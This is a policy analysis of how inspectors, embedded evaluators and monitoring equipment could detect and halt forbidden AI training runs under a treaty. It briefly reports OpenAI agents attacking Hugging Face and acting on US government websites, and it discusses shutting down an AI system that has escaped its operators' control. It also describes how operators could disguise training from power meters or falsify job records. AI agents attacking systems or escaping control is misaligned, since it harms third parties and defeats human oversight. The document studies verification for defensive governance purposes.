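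The government reversed itself fairly quickly. It let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 two weeks later and lifted the controls on June 30, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A government can act on incomplete evidence more easily when it can undo a mistake. But the restrictions lasted 18 days, longer than all of Run B, and an innocent company would consider a halt that long a serious penalty.

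If a firm refused to stop a run, cutting its power would be slow in the United States. Colgan and colleagues studied how authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped its operators' control, and found that neither federal nor state officials could legally cut its electricity quickly. The realistic route was a court order. Even disconnection might not stop the computers at first, since backup power kept data centers running when their grid connection failed in two recent events.

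A forbidden training run should be easier to stop than the system Colgan and colleagues had in mind, because it has an owner, an address and people who can turn the machines off, and a court can threaten those people with prison. Colgan and colleagues describe shutdown by the data center's operator as a separate, earlier step, which fails if the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised. With a hidden run, the operator may well be unwilling. Where the government must first persuade a judge, the halt could take several days, and Run B completes about 7 percent of its work each day.

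Some officials and executives want governments to have clearer powers to stop AI models. A California state report published on November 16 proposes that officials be able to order an immediate halt to a model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat, with judicial review afterward, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The legislature would have to create this power, which the state lacks today. The proposal suits short runs because judicial review would not delay the halt, though the test of imminent catastrophe might be hard to meet for a model that is still in training. Mynavi News reports that Amodei's proposal goes further and would let authorities block training as well as release if a model fell short of the safety or security standards for its level of capability.

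A developer that wants to stop a training run can do so very quickly. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that OpenAI paused training of its newest models in September, within hours of disclosing that it was investigating its agents' behavior on US government websites. It was the company's second such pause in three months. In any of these arrangements, most of the response time is spent waiting for someone with authority over the building to decide to stop the run, or for someone else to force them to.

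### When the firm is the violator

When a firm is deceiving its own government, inspectors would be faster if they could deal with data centers directly, as critics of state-routed verification usually argue. Suppose inspectors already have a right to enter and need a day to get there. If suspicion arises on day 10, they are inside on day 11, eleven days earlier than in the first table. They find Run B three-quarters complete, rather than arriving a week after it finished. Seven of the eleven days are saved because inspectors don't have to prepare an accusation against a state, and the other four because they don't have to go through the treaty's procedure for notice and access.

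The foreign government could also privately tell the host about its suspicion, another quick route that critics of state routing tend to leave out. If the host needed two days to obtain a warrant and send its own officers, they would enter on day 12, only a day after the international inspectors. Unlike the inspectors, the officers could also halt the run, though they might have to return to the judge for an order.

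The private tip depends on trust, though. The United States might not want to tell China what it knew about a Chinese company, since the tip could reveal how it knew, and it might worry that Chinese officials would warn the company instead of investigating it. Direct access is most valuable when the host government is honest but other countries can't be sure of that, because foreign inspectors who have seen the machines stop can give those countries assurance that the host's own police can't.

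### When the government is the violator

A right of direct access saves much less time if the host government is behind the run. The guards work for that government and can keep inspectors out whatever the treaty permits. Wasil and colleagues class all on-site inspections as methods that require the suspected nation's approval, and a government that gave its approval when it signed the treaty can still refuse entry years later. Satellites, informants and intercepted messages do not need that approval, but they produce suspicion more often than proof.

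Direct access would make a refusal clear sooner. Under the chemical rules, the host in the first table can keep inspectors outside until day 22 without breaking any deadline, and until then its rivals cannot tell a violator from a government that is protecting its secrets. With an agreed right of immediate entry, refusing inspectors on day 11 would already be a breach. This would leave 62 days to apply pressure for Run A instead of 51, and less than four days for Run B instead of none.

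It is less clear what rivals could do with those days. In the MIRI draft, the consensus rule that lets the United States or China block an inspection of itself also lets it block a finding of a violation or a call for sanctions. The other country could still impose its own sanctions or take Protective Actions. If a country refuses an inspection with two months of training left, diplomats have some time to offer it a way out, such as a supervised shutdown. A refusal with four days left pushes the accuser toward sabotage or an attack on a nuclear-armed state, and most governments would probably not take that risk over a refused inspection.

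## Inspectors with standing access to laboratories and data centers

Under standing access, a state agrees once that inspectors may be present, or may enter without a new request for each visit. If suspicion arises on day 10, inspectors could be inside the data center on day 11 instead of day 22, because there is no formal accusation, there are no perimeter talks, and inspectors who live nearby don't have to fly in.

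Standing access saves less time once inspectors are inside. They still have to recognize that the machines are running a forbidden job, report it, and wait for someone with authority to stop it.

### Four degrees of access

Clearing inspectors in advance is the least demanding option for a state, which approves a list of names, issues long-lasting visas and designates airports. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires most of this, though many members have not done it. Clearance prevents a consulate from adding a week to the process, but the treaty's other deadlines remain, so inspectors would still enter on day 22.

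Nuclear inspectors already use short-notice entry. The Additional Protocol, a 1997 supplement to nuclear safeguards agreements, lets the IAEA visit places outside its routine inspections on 24 hours' notice. Inspectors who are already at a nuclear site for another reason can ask to see any other building there on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The standard safeguards agreement also lets the IAEA make some routine inspections with no notice at all.

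Uranium enrichment plants may be the closest nuclear equivalent of a large data center. The same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, and their design is secret. In the early 1980s, the countries with this technology agreed on a compromise with inspectors. Inspectors can make a limited number of unannounced requests each year to enter the centrifuge hall, and the operator must let them in within two hours. That gives the operator time to cover sensitive equipment but not to rearrange the pipework. An AI developer could save a checkpoint and stop a job well within two hours, so the same rule would work at a data center only if inspectors could also see records of what had been running.

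Each state consented to these rules and can later stop cooperating. Iran was applying the Additional Protocol in January 2020, yet for about seven months it kept inspectors out of two locations covered by the 24-hour rule. It stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

Short notice also helps little unless inspectors visit often or have a good tip. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. At that rate, a little over two per facility each year, random visits would rarely coincide with a run as short as Run B.

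Resident inspectors avoid this problem because they are there every day. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah. The Americans checked that no vehicle leaving Votkinsk carried the banned SS-20. They had to distinguish it from the longer-range SS-25, which the factory could still lawfully make and which had a similar-looking stage.

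A missile stage can leave a factory only on a large vehicle, so a small team of inspectors was able to watch the exits and leave the rest of the plant alone. A model's weights can leave a data center on a hard drive or through a cable, so resident inspectors there would have to watch the work itself.

Full read access to a firm's records is the most intrusive form of standing access. Inspectors could see which jobs had run on which chips, read the code, and search messages between employees. Arms control has no close precedent for this, since nuclear inspectors audit a plant's accounts of its nuclear material but don't read its employees' emails.

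| Form of access | What it removes | Inspectors inside if suspicion arises on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors cleared in advance | Problems with visas and airports | Day 22 |
| Entry at 24 hours' notice | The formal accusation and perimeter talks | Day 11 |
| Resident inspectors | Notice and travel | Already there |
| Residents with full read access | Much of the search for evidence | Already there |

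The second row assumes that whoever has the suspicion reports it to the inspectorate the same day. An intelligence service might hesitate, but a private tip is easier to give than a public accusation. And if inspectors routinely make short-notice visits, the host can't tell which one followed a tip.

### From recognition to a halt

Suppose resident inspectors need one day to report a forbidden run after they recognize it, and the host needs two more days to stop it. Both figures are assumptions. The table shows how far each run gets by then.

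| Time to recognize the run | Run stops | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Day 4 | 5% complete | 27% complete |
| 3 days | Day 6 | 8% | 41% |
| 7 days | Day 10 | 14% | 68% |
| 14 days | Day 17 | 23% | Over |

In every row of the table, resident inspectors would recognize Run A early enough for the host to stop it. Even if they took two weeks, more than three-quarters of the work would remain. Run B is harder because it passes 10^26 FLOP, the illustrative danger line, on day 3. Even if inspectors recognized it within a day, it would cross the line while their report and the order to stop were being processed.

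How quickly inspectors recognize a training run depends on whether the operator disguises it. A single job on 200,000 chips would stand out in any honest list of a cluster's jobs. But a violator could divide the run into many jobs and label them as work for customers, and inspectors would then have to check the labels against code, data and network traffic.

The investigation of OpenAI's agents after their July attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of how slow inspections could be. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another organization visited the company. They had two days on site at first, and two further invitations brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they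 considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than human researchers'.

They were trying to work out why a large group of agents had behaved as it did, which is much harder than telling whether a set of chips is training a model. Identifying an undisguised run would therefore probably take less than a week, though a disguised one might take a week or more.

### Whole-lab inspection

Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, make the most developed proposal for full access in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. They call it whole-lab inspection. The United States and China would station inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk through offices and data centers, question employees and examine hardware. They would also have read-only access to company messages, work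 logs, code and data on how the chips were being used.

Choussat and Khoja argue that a slowdown agreement doesn't have to wait for better technology. Others think it does, because countries will refuse any monitoring that exposes their secrets, and the tools that could check a data center without exposing them are not yet robust against a government. A state could, for example, extract secret keys from the hardware or fake the record of what its chips were doing. Whole-lab inspection doesn't need these tools because it gives up on privacy and lets inspectors read the original records and question the people who wrote them.

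Choussat and Khoja write that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments and of the jobs people submit. Inspectors would get read permission for these systems and could use AI agents to search them for possible violations. They could start with the jobs that use the most computing power, a sensible order for catching Run A or Run B.

The same access would let governments enforce rules that they cannot enforce by counting chips. Inspectors could check how long AI agents work without supervision, or which skills a company is training into an existing model. A job as small as Thomson, which used a few hundred chips, would probably be visible in the team's messages and code, even though it would hardly affect a building's electricity use.

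I think the proposal would work better against a firm than against a government. Read-only access shows inspectors what is in the company's systems, but a state running a secret project could keep it on separate machines, with staff who never mentioned it at work. Choussat and Khoja expect inspectors to make unapproved runs extremely difficult to hide, and that seems right for a company with thousands of employees and ordinary office software. I am less sure it is right for a secret state project with a few dozen staff who know that foreign inspectors read everything.

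### Evaluators invited by companies

Outsiders have begun working inside AI companies, but under agreements with the companies rather than a treaty. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether a company followed its own safety commitments, report incidents, and study models both during and after training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

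Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving standing access to a team from METR. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators can see information Anthropic won't publish, including commercially sensitive details of computing and training. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticize these redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

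Some things remain off limits, including customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The same restriction would hinder a treaty inspector, because the European Commission's shortcut for estimating training computation requires the number of parameters, which a company might well treat as part of the architecture. Inspectors could use chip-hours instead, but they would lose a way of checking the company's figure.

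OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors and narrower terms. The assessors can see some of the material OpenAI's researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and that METR's alignment assessment will cover one large reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues it falls short of what Altman promised.

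The restrictions on talking to staff would matter most to an inspector. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

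These evaluators look for dangerous behavior in models, not for forbidden runs, so an evaluator invited to study one run has no particular reason to notice another. They are still relevant to timing because they are present during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

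Treaty inspectors would also need powers that neither company has granted. The company could not choose the inspectors or end their stay, and they could report a finding to the inspectorate the same day instead of publishing it after a review. Legislation could provide some of these powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for a future law. Such a law could require firms to accept evaluators, but it would not bind foreign governments.

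Even voluntary access took weeks to arrange. Anthropic took 33 days to get from its pledge to the announcement that METR had started, and OpenAI took 65 days to announce its assessors. Run B could have started and finished in either period, so inspectors need to have access before anyone suspects anything.

### Access in China

Chinese regulators have more power to examine training than outside evaluators do. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology interviewed by The Indian Express, says China's binding rules on generative AI let regulators inspect training data and algorithms. The rules don't give outside evaluators continuing access to laboratories during development. A newer Chinese framework recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is only guidance and gives evaluators no right of access.

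The binding rules apply when a company offers a service to the public. A forbidden training run would happen before that, and a government laboratory might never offer its model to anyone. China could probably place its own officials in a company's data center more easily than it could admit foreign inspectors. An agreement that gave foreign inspectors standing access would need new rules for them.

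### Secrets and searches

Foreign inspectors with full read access would be very well placed to spy. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal AI companies' secrets easily. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss discoveries on company message boards, and a foreign government can bribe insiders or break into networks. They argue that if rivals learn most of these secrets anyway, inspections would reveal little more.

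This reply is weaker than it looks, because an inspector could read the whole record and ask questions about it, while a spy who steals some files has to guess what is missing. An agreement that capped computing power might also make these secrets more valuable, since better algorithms would become the main lawful way to improve a model. The exception would be an agreement that also restricted research on algorithms, which whole-lab inspection could allow. The reply also leaves out military work, which governments protect much more carefully than companies protect their Slack messages.

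One answer is to keep military work in a closed part of the data center and limit the number of chips there. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a closed area of that size could not hide a run like A or B. But the same chips could reach the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. Closed areas are therefore compatible with a high threshold but barely compatible with a low one.

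American companies could also object that permanent inspection amounts to an unconstitutional search. The Fourth Amendment covers businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that federal workplace inspectors needed a warrant if the owner refused entry. A neutral inspection plan could justify the warrant without evidence against the firm. Some heavily regulated industries have less protection, but in 2015 the Court listed only four that it had recognized: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards.

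A neutral plan for visits might satisfy that standard, but a court could be warier of inspectors who are always on site and read everything. Consent would be a safer legal basis. Belfield (2024) suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. A firm that wanted the chips would then agree to inspections in advance, though it might later argue that it had no real choice. The government's own facilities don't raise this problem, because the government can consent for itself.

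### Finding inspectors and keeping them independent

A team of thirty inspectors, the size of the one at Votkinsk, could keep only six posts staffed around the clock, because each post takes about five people once shifts and leave are counted. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raised a similar concern about the METR team. He said six people with an employee's access would also receive an employee's volume of documents and would spend most of their time keeping up.

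Teams of thirty at 50 large data centers would mean 1,500 inspectors. The OPCW has about 100, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They put inspectors' pay at the OPCW and the IAEA at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying all thirty people at one site $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year, or about 0.05 percent of the price of Run B's chips. Governments could afford that. Persuading 1,500 capable people to leave better-paid work would be harder, although many of the posts would require someone who can read a job log, not design a model.

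Residents may also grow too close to the people they inspect, a problem usually called capture. They share offices with the staff, depend on them for explanations, and may hope to work for the company one day. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

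The early arrangements don't all meet this standard. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Mowshowitz thinks the work at OpenAI by Goodfire, another of the four assessors, looks much like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

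Inspectors sent by a rival state would have less reason to be lenient with the host. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined, bilateral agreements used the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time, as at Votkinsk. Such inspectors are more likely to exaggerate a violation than to overlook one, so other countries may not believe them. An international inspectorate is more credible but has to rotate its staff to guard against capture. The OPCW limits employment to seven years, so it keeps losing experienced people.

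Employees also have to feel safe talking to inspectors. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed it was over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this and said all three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. One of the dismissed men said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An agreement that relied on staff to reveal a run early would need to protect them by law.

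### Sites that nobody declared

Standing access applies most naturally to declared sites. A government that expects resident inspectors in every declared data center has a strong reason to build an undeclared one. The IAEA's short-notice rules cover part of the same gap in nuclear inspections, because inspectors can also ask to take environmental samples at undeclared sites. Those samples can pick up uranium particles, but a training run leaves no comparable trace outside the building.

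Choussat and Khoja would look for hidden sites by counting chips. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could compare production and sales records with the number of chips at declared sites, then check satellite images and electricity data as well. This would work well if a million chips were missing, but badly for the 368 that Thomson needed, because so small a gap could be mistaken for an ordinary counting error.

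Resident inspectors could indirectly help find undisclosed sites. With access to staff and records, they may notice that a company's best engineers have stopped coming to work, or that it is paying for a building nobody has mentioned. They would then need short-notice access to that building, so resident inspection works best when combined with the right to inspect other sites.

### Escorts who cannot delay inspectors

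Governments are unlikely to let foreign inspectors walk around a sensitive data center alone. Nuclear safeguards use a compromise in which a state may send officials to accompany IAEA inspectors, but the officials must not delay or impede them. The government sees everything the inspectors see and can object to a particular question without stopping the visit.

To catch short training runs, an AI agreement would have to specify what happens when the government escort is late. The simplest rule is that inspectors enter when the notice period ends, even if the escort has not arrived. The government could then avoid unescorted inspections by keeping duty officers near its large data centers.

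A government escort can also slow inspectors without denying them access to any room, for example by sitting in on every interview. According to Reuters, METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Treaty inspectors would need the same right, because otherwise an employee who knew about a hidden training run would have to describe it in front of the government running it.

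The arrangement could speed up the response if the official had legal power to order a halt on the spot. If inspectors recognized Run B within a day and the official stopped it the day after, the run would end on day 2, 14 percent complete and at about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, below the illustrative danger line. This works only if the government wants the run to stop. Otherwise the inspectors can only report what they saw, provided they can still get a message out.

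## Monitoring equipment installed before a run begins

A team of thirty resident inspectors can staff six posts around the clock, while a meter on a power cable takes readings continuously all year. Equipment installed before a run starts also removes much of the delay before anyone suspects the run, which no treaty deadline can shorten. The time saved depends on who receives the data, because a ministry can take a week to pass on a reading that took five minutes to collect.

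International inspectorates already rely heavily on equipment. The IAEA has cameras, seals and data links at declared nuclear sites, and the body that prepares for the nuclear test ban has a network of 337 monitoring facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, at Uppsala University, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. They found that inspectors who worked for an institution used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. This is only a correlation, but part of the reason may be that a permanent institution, which an AI inspectorate would also be, has the budget and staff to maintain equipment for decades.

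### What the equipment records

The table lists the main options. The times are rough estimates for equipment that works as intended.

| Equipment | What it records | How soon it could reveal a run | Who receives the data first | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Owner and location of each chip | Months ahead, if many chips are missing | The body that keeps the register | Possible now with physical counts |
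| Cameras and seals | Chips moved, cabinets opened | Only indirectly | Inspectorate or host state | Routine at nuclear sites |
| External power meters | Changes in power use | Minutes to a day | Whoever controls the meter | Tests on one chip, simulations of whole sites |
| Network taps | Data passing between machines | Hours to days | Usually the operator, who stores it | Designs |
| Job logs with sample re-runs | What each chip was supposedly doing | Days to weeks | The operator | Research |
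| Reports from the chips | Fingerprints of weights, location | Seconds if sent, otherwise at the next visit | A central server, or nobody until the visit | Needs more secure chips |

A chip register gives the earliest warning, because missing chips can reveal a hidden cluster before it trains anything. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start a register immediately by having inspectors count chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Chips could also report their own location by measuring how long messages take to travel to servers in known places. That would require better security than current chips have, since an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

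Cameras and seals are the most mature equipment, but they can't show whether a chip is training a model or using one to answer questions. They are more useful for chips that are supposed to be off. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors or approved devices check continually that hardware stays off when its owners are required to power it down.

### Shavit's weight snapshots

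To find a forbidden run at a declared data center, inspectors need a record of the computing itself. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to create one, and much of the later research builds on it. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The scheme has five steps:

1. Governments jointly track advanced chips from the factory onward and keep a directory of their owners.
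2. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner stores the copy. The chip also computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints. At first it gives inspectors only hashes of these records.
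4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. For every snapshot they find, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. Inspectors re-run short segments of it on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results with the next checkpoint.

A snapshot without a matching transcript exposes an undeclared run. Inspectors can read the size of a run from a genuine transcript.

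The last step is the least certain. Training with the same data and settings produces almost the same weights each time, so a false transcript is very unlikely to match by accident. It is not known whether a determined developer could construct a false transcript that matches, and researchers have defeated earlier versions of the method. Shavit suggests making developers commit to their data and settings at the start, before they can know which weights the chips will record. This is difficult for reinforcement learning, which generates its data during training.

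Inspectors would need to examine surprisingly few chips. If a run uses a share *x* of the chips for *L* days, and each chip saves *f* snapshots a day on average, a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot of the run with probability

*q = x(1 − exp(−fL)).*

The chance that a sample of *s* chips includes at least one such chip is

*P = 1 − (1 − q)^s.*

This is a simplified version of Shavit's formula. The next table applies it to a site with a million chips, each saving one snapshot every ten days on average, the rate Shavit uses in his examples.

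| Run | Chips to inspect for a 90% chance |
|---|---|
| Run B: all chips, 15 days | 2 |
| Run A: 200,000 chips, 73 days | 11 |
| 10,000 chips, 28 days | About 245 |
| 1,000 chips, 29 days | About 2,400 |

Because the hashes remain on the chips after the run, an operator gains little by stopping the job when inspectors give notice. Shavit aimed to catch a run within 30 days of its end. He estimated that about 232 inspectors could do this for runs of around 10^25 FLOP in a world with ten million chips. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

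Inspectors could also use snapshots while a run is in progress. On day 3 of Run B, sampling eight chips would give a 90 percent chance of finding a snapshot. Shavit also describes a faster version, in which each chip sends its hash to a central server trusted by the inspectorate, then waits for a reply before resuming work. The inspectorate would have the hash within seconds and could ask the developer to explain it the same day.

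All this assumes that the chips have the necessary security features. By 2023 chipmakers had sold hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, many without those features, and Shavit warned that it might not be possible to add them. He would also exempt some chips at first, because there was no reliable way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling.

### Accounting for chip time

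Later proposals use such records to account for all the computing in a data center, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of every job, and inspectors check a sample of the entries by re-running them. The site passes if the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

How well this works depends on the threshold. In a 30-day month, a million chips provide 720 million chip-hours. Run B needs about 350 million, so to hide it, the operator would have to fabricate records of lawful work for nearly half the site's monthly chip-hours. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's cap, needs about 700,000 chip-hours at the same efficiency. That is about 0.1% of the month's total, which could be smaller than ordinary errors in the accounts.

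The operator also has to submit the accounts often. If it submitted them monthly, inspectors might not see the gap left by Run B until the run was over. Daily accounts would show the gap on the second day, unless the operator made a false entry, which a sample re-run might expose.

Network taps could make records harder to falsify. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes taps that record traffic between machines. The operator keeps the full records but commits to them in advance, so it can't rewrite them later. Inspectors then choose random parts to examine on an isolated computer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device for a similar purpose, but its design is still schematic.

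### What FlashProve can and cannot prove

With the right cryptography, an operator could prove what its chips had computed without inspectors re-running anything or reading its data. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University, Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. FlashProve, which Anthropic released on November 2, 2026, shows that this is possible for a short reply from a large model but far from practical for training.

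A company using FlashProve first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of a model's weights. It can then attach a proof to each reply that lets anyone check, without seeing the weights, that this model produced the reply. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta. One H100 could process about 110 tokens a second, and checking the proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

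Producing FlashProve's proofs takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as processing the same text normally, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Anthropic says an earlier system needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds at its measured speed.

Regulators could use such proofs to check that a company serves only approved models, one of the uses Anthropic suggests. But each proof covers only one reply. It doesn't show how the developer trained the model or what the other chips in the building were doing. Even if someone extended the method to training with the same relative overhead, proving all of Run B would keep its million chips busy for another three to four years.

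Each proof from *Sable* (2026) reveals a little about the model, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) belongs to a separate line of research on proofs of training itself, which remain impractical for the largest runs.

### Detecting training from power use

Power meters are much simpler than cryptographic proofs, and two papers from autumn 2026 suggest that such meters could detect training quickly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded it for five seconds at a time while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software separated training from inference (using a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not encountered. The chip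 also measures its own power use, but the operator's software reports those readings and could falsify them.

A probe on every chip would mean a million probes for Run B. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether one meter for a whole facility would be enough. During training, the chips alternate in step, about once a second, between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm that inference doesn't normally have. In simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of the five-minute periods without a main training run. An electricity company's half-hourly readings would miss the rhythm.

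The simulated operators then tried to hide their training. Against the most effective disguise, the method still caught 87 percent of runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. Nearly all the other runs would have stayed hidden however long the meter was in place. But in a test with a very small model, the disguise made training use 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. At that rate, Run B would take 28 days instead of 15, giving inspectors almost two extra weeks.

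Scher and Thiergart had expected it to be difficult to identify a hidden run from power use, and these results are a good reason to be more hopeful. But the results come from simulations, not a real data center. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test measured power data but lack the hardware. Their simulations also gave the hidden run nine-tenths of the site's AI workload, so a run on a fifth of the chips could be much harder to detect. Meter readings also can't be used to distinguish forbidden training from permitted training, so they are less useful at a site where some training is legal.

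### How soon the methods could be ready

Researchers who have surveyed the field agree that monitoring is feasible in principle but disagree about how much is possible now. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research. One exception was a secure processor attached to existing chips. They thought engineers could design and test a version of it in less than two years. In the meantime they would rely on physical access.

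The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic about technology. It finds that countries could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and that rules on AI in data centers could become verifiable within a few years given serious effort. These findings are more persuasive because they rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The report is less optimistic about access alone, noting that a person standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

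*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification. Three use equipment: security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should eventually be able to verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all six. The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but violators could probably get around the equipment until much more research is done.

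That report covers the use of thousands of chips for multiple months. Run A fits that description, but Run B and the three-week Thomson job on 368 chips do not. Even if all six layers worked as designed, they might not catch a two-week run.

Shih and colleagues, in their November 2026 paper for the Safe AI Forum, sort verification methods into three complementary groups, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also consider how the United States and China could advance verification research that both sides trust. Trust also affects timing, because a government may refuse to install a device that its rival developed alone, even if it works well.

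Most designers of agreements still expect to need people on site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals and found that seven included on-site inspectors, four included monitoring built into chips, and three included re-running declared work. The field is small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people attended an early workshop on AI treaty verification, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a similar event in May 2026.

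### Alarms that need no accuser

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors could not act on even a perfect sensor's reading until a government made an accusation based on it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose removing this step for AI. A global network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns in the use of cloud services, and data that companies volunteer, and an anomaly in computing would automatically trigger the right to an inspection. They argue that governments tend not to request challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful patron, so verification can't depend on a state's willingness to accuse.

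An automatic trigger would save the seven days that the accusing government needed in the first worked case. It would also make an inspection less insulting, since no rival would have chosen to request it. The negotiators would have to agree in advance on a trigger, such as a full day of apparent training at a site with no declared run. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the exact calibration to later work.

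Whether governments would accept automatic inspections depends largely on how often the alarm is wrong. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that no published study had measured the false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Simulations by Kimpson and colleagues give a first estimate. With false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute periods, a lawful site would produce about three false alarms a day, and 50 sites would produce about 144 a day. If the inspectorate instead combined each day's readings, the 50 sites together would produce roughly 20 to 30 false alarms a year. An inspectorate could investigate that many, whereas catching Run B through random visits took 4,400 visits a year.

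Real sites would probably produce more false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues warn that some lawful work has a rhythm similar to that of training, including large batches of inference and some non-AI programs. A site that did such work every week could set off an alarm every week. The inspectorate could reduce the burden by first asking for the site's sealed job logs and sending people only if it couldn't explain the reading from the logs.

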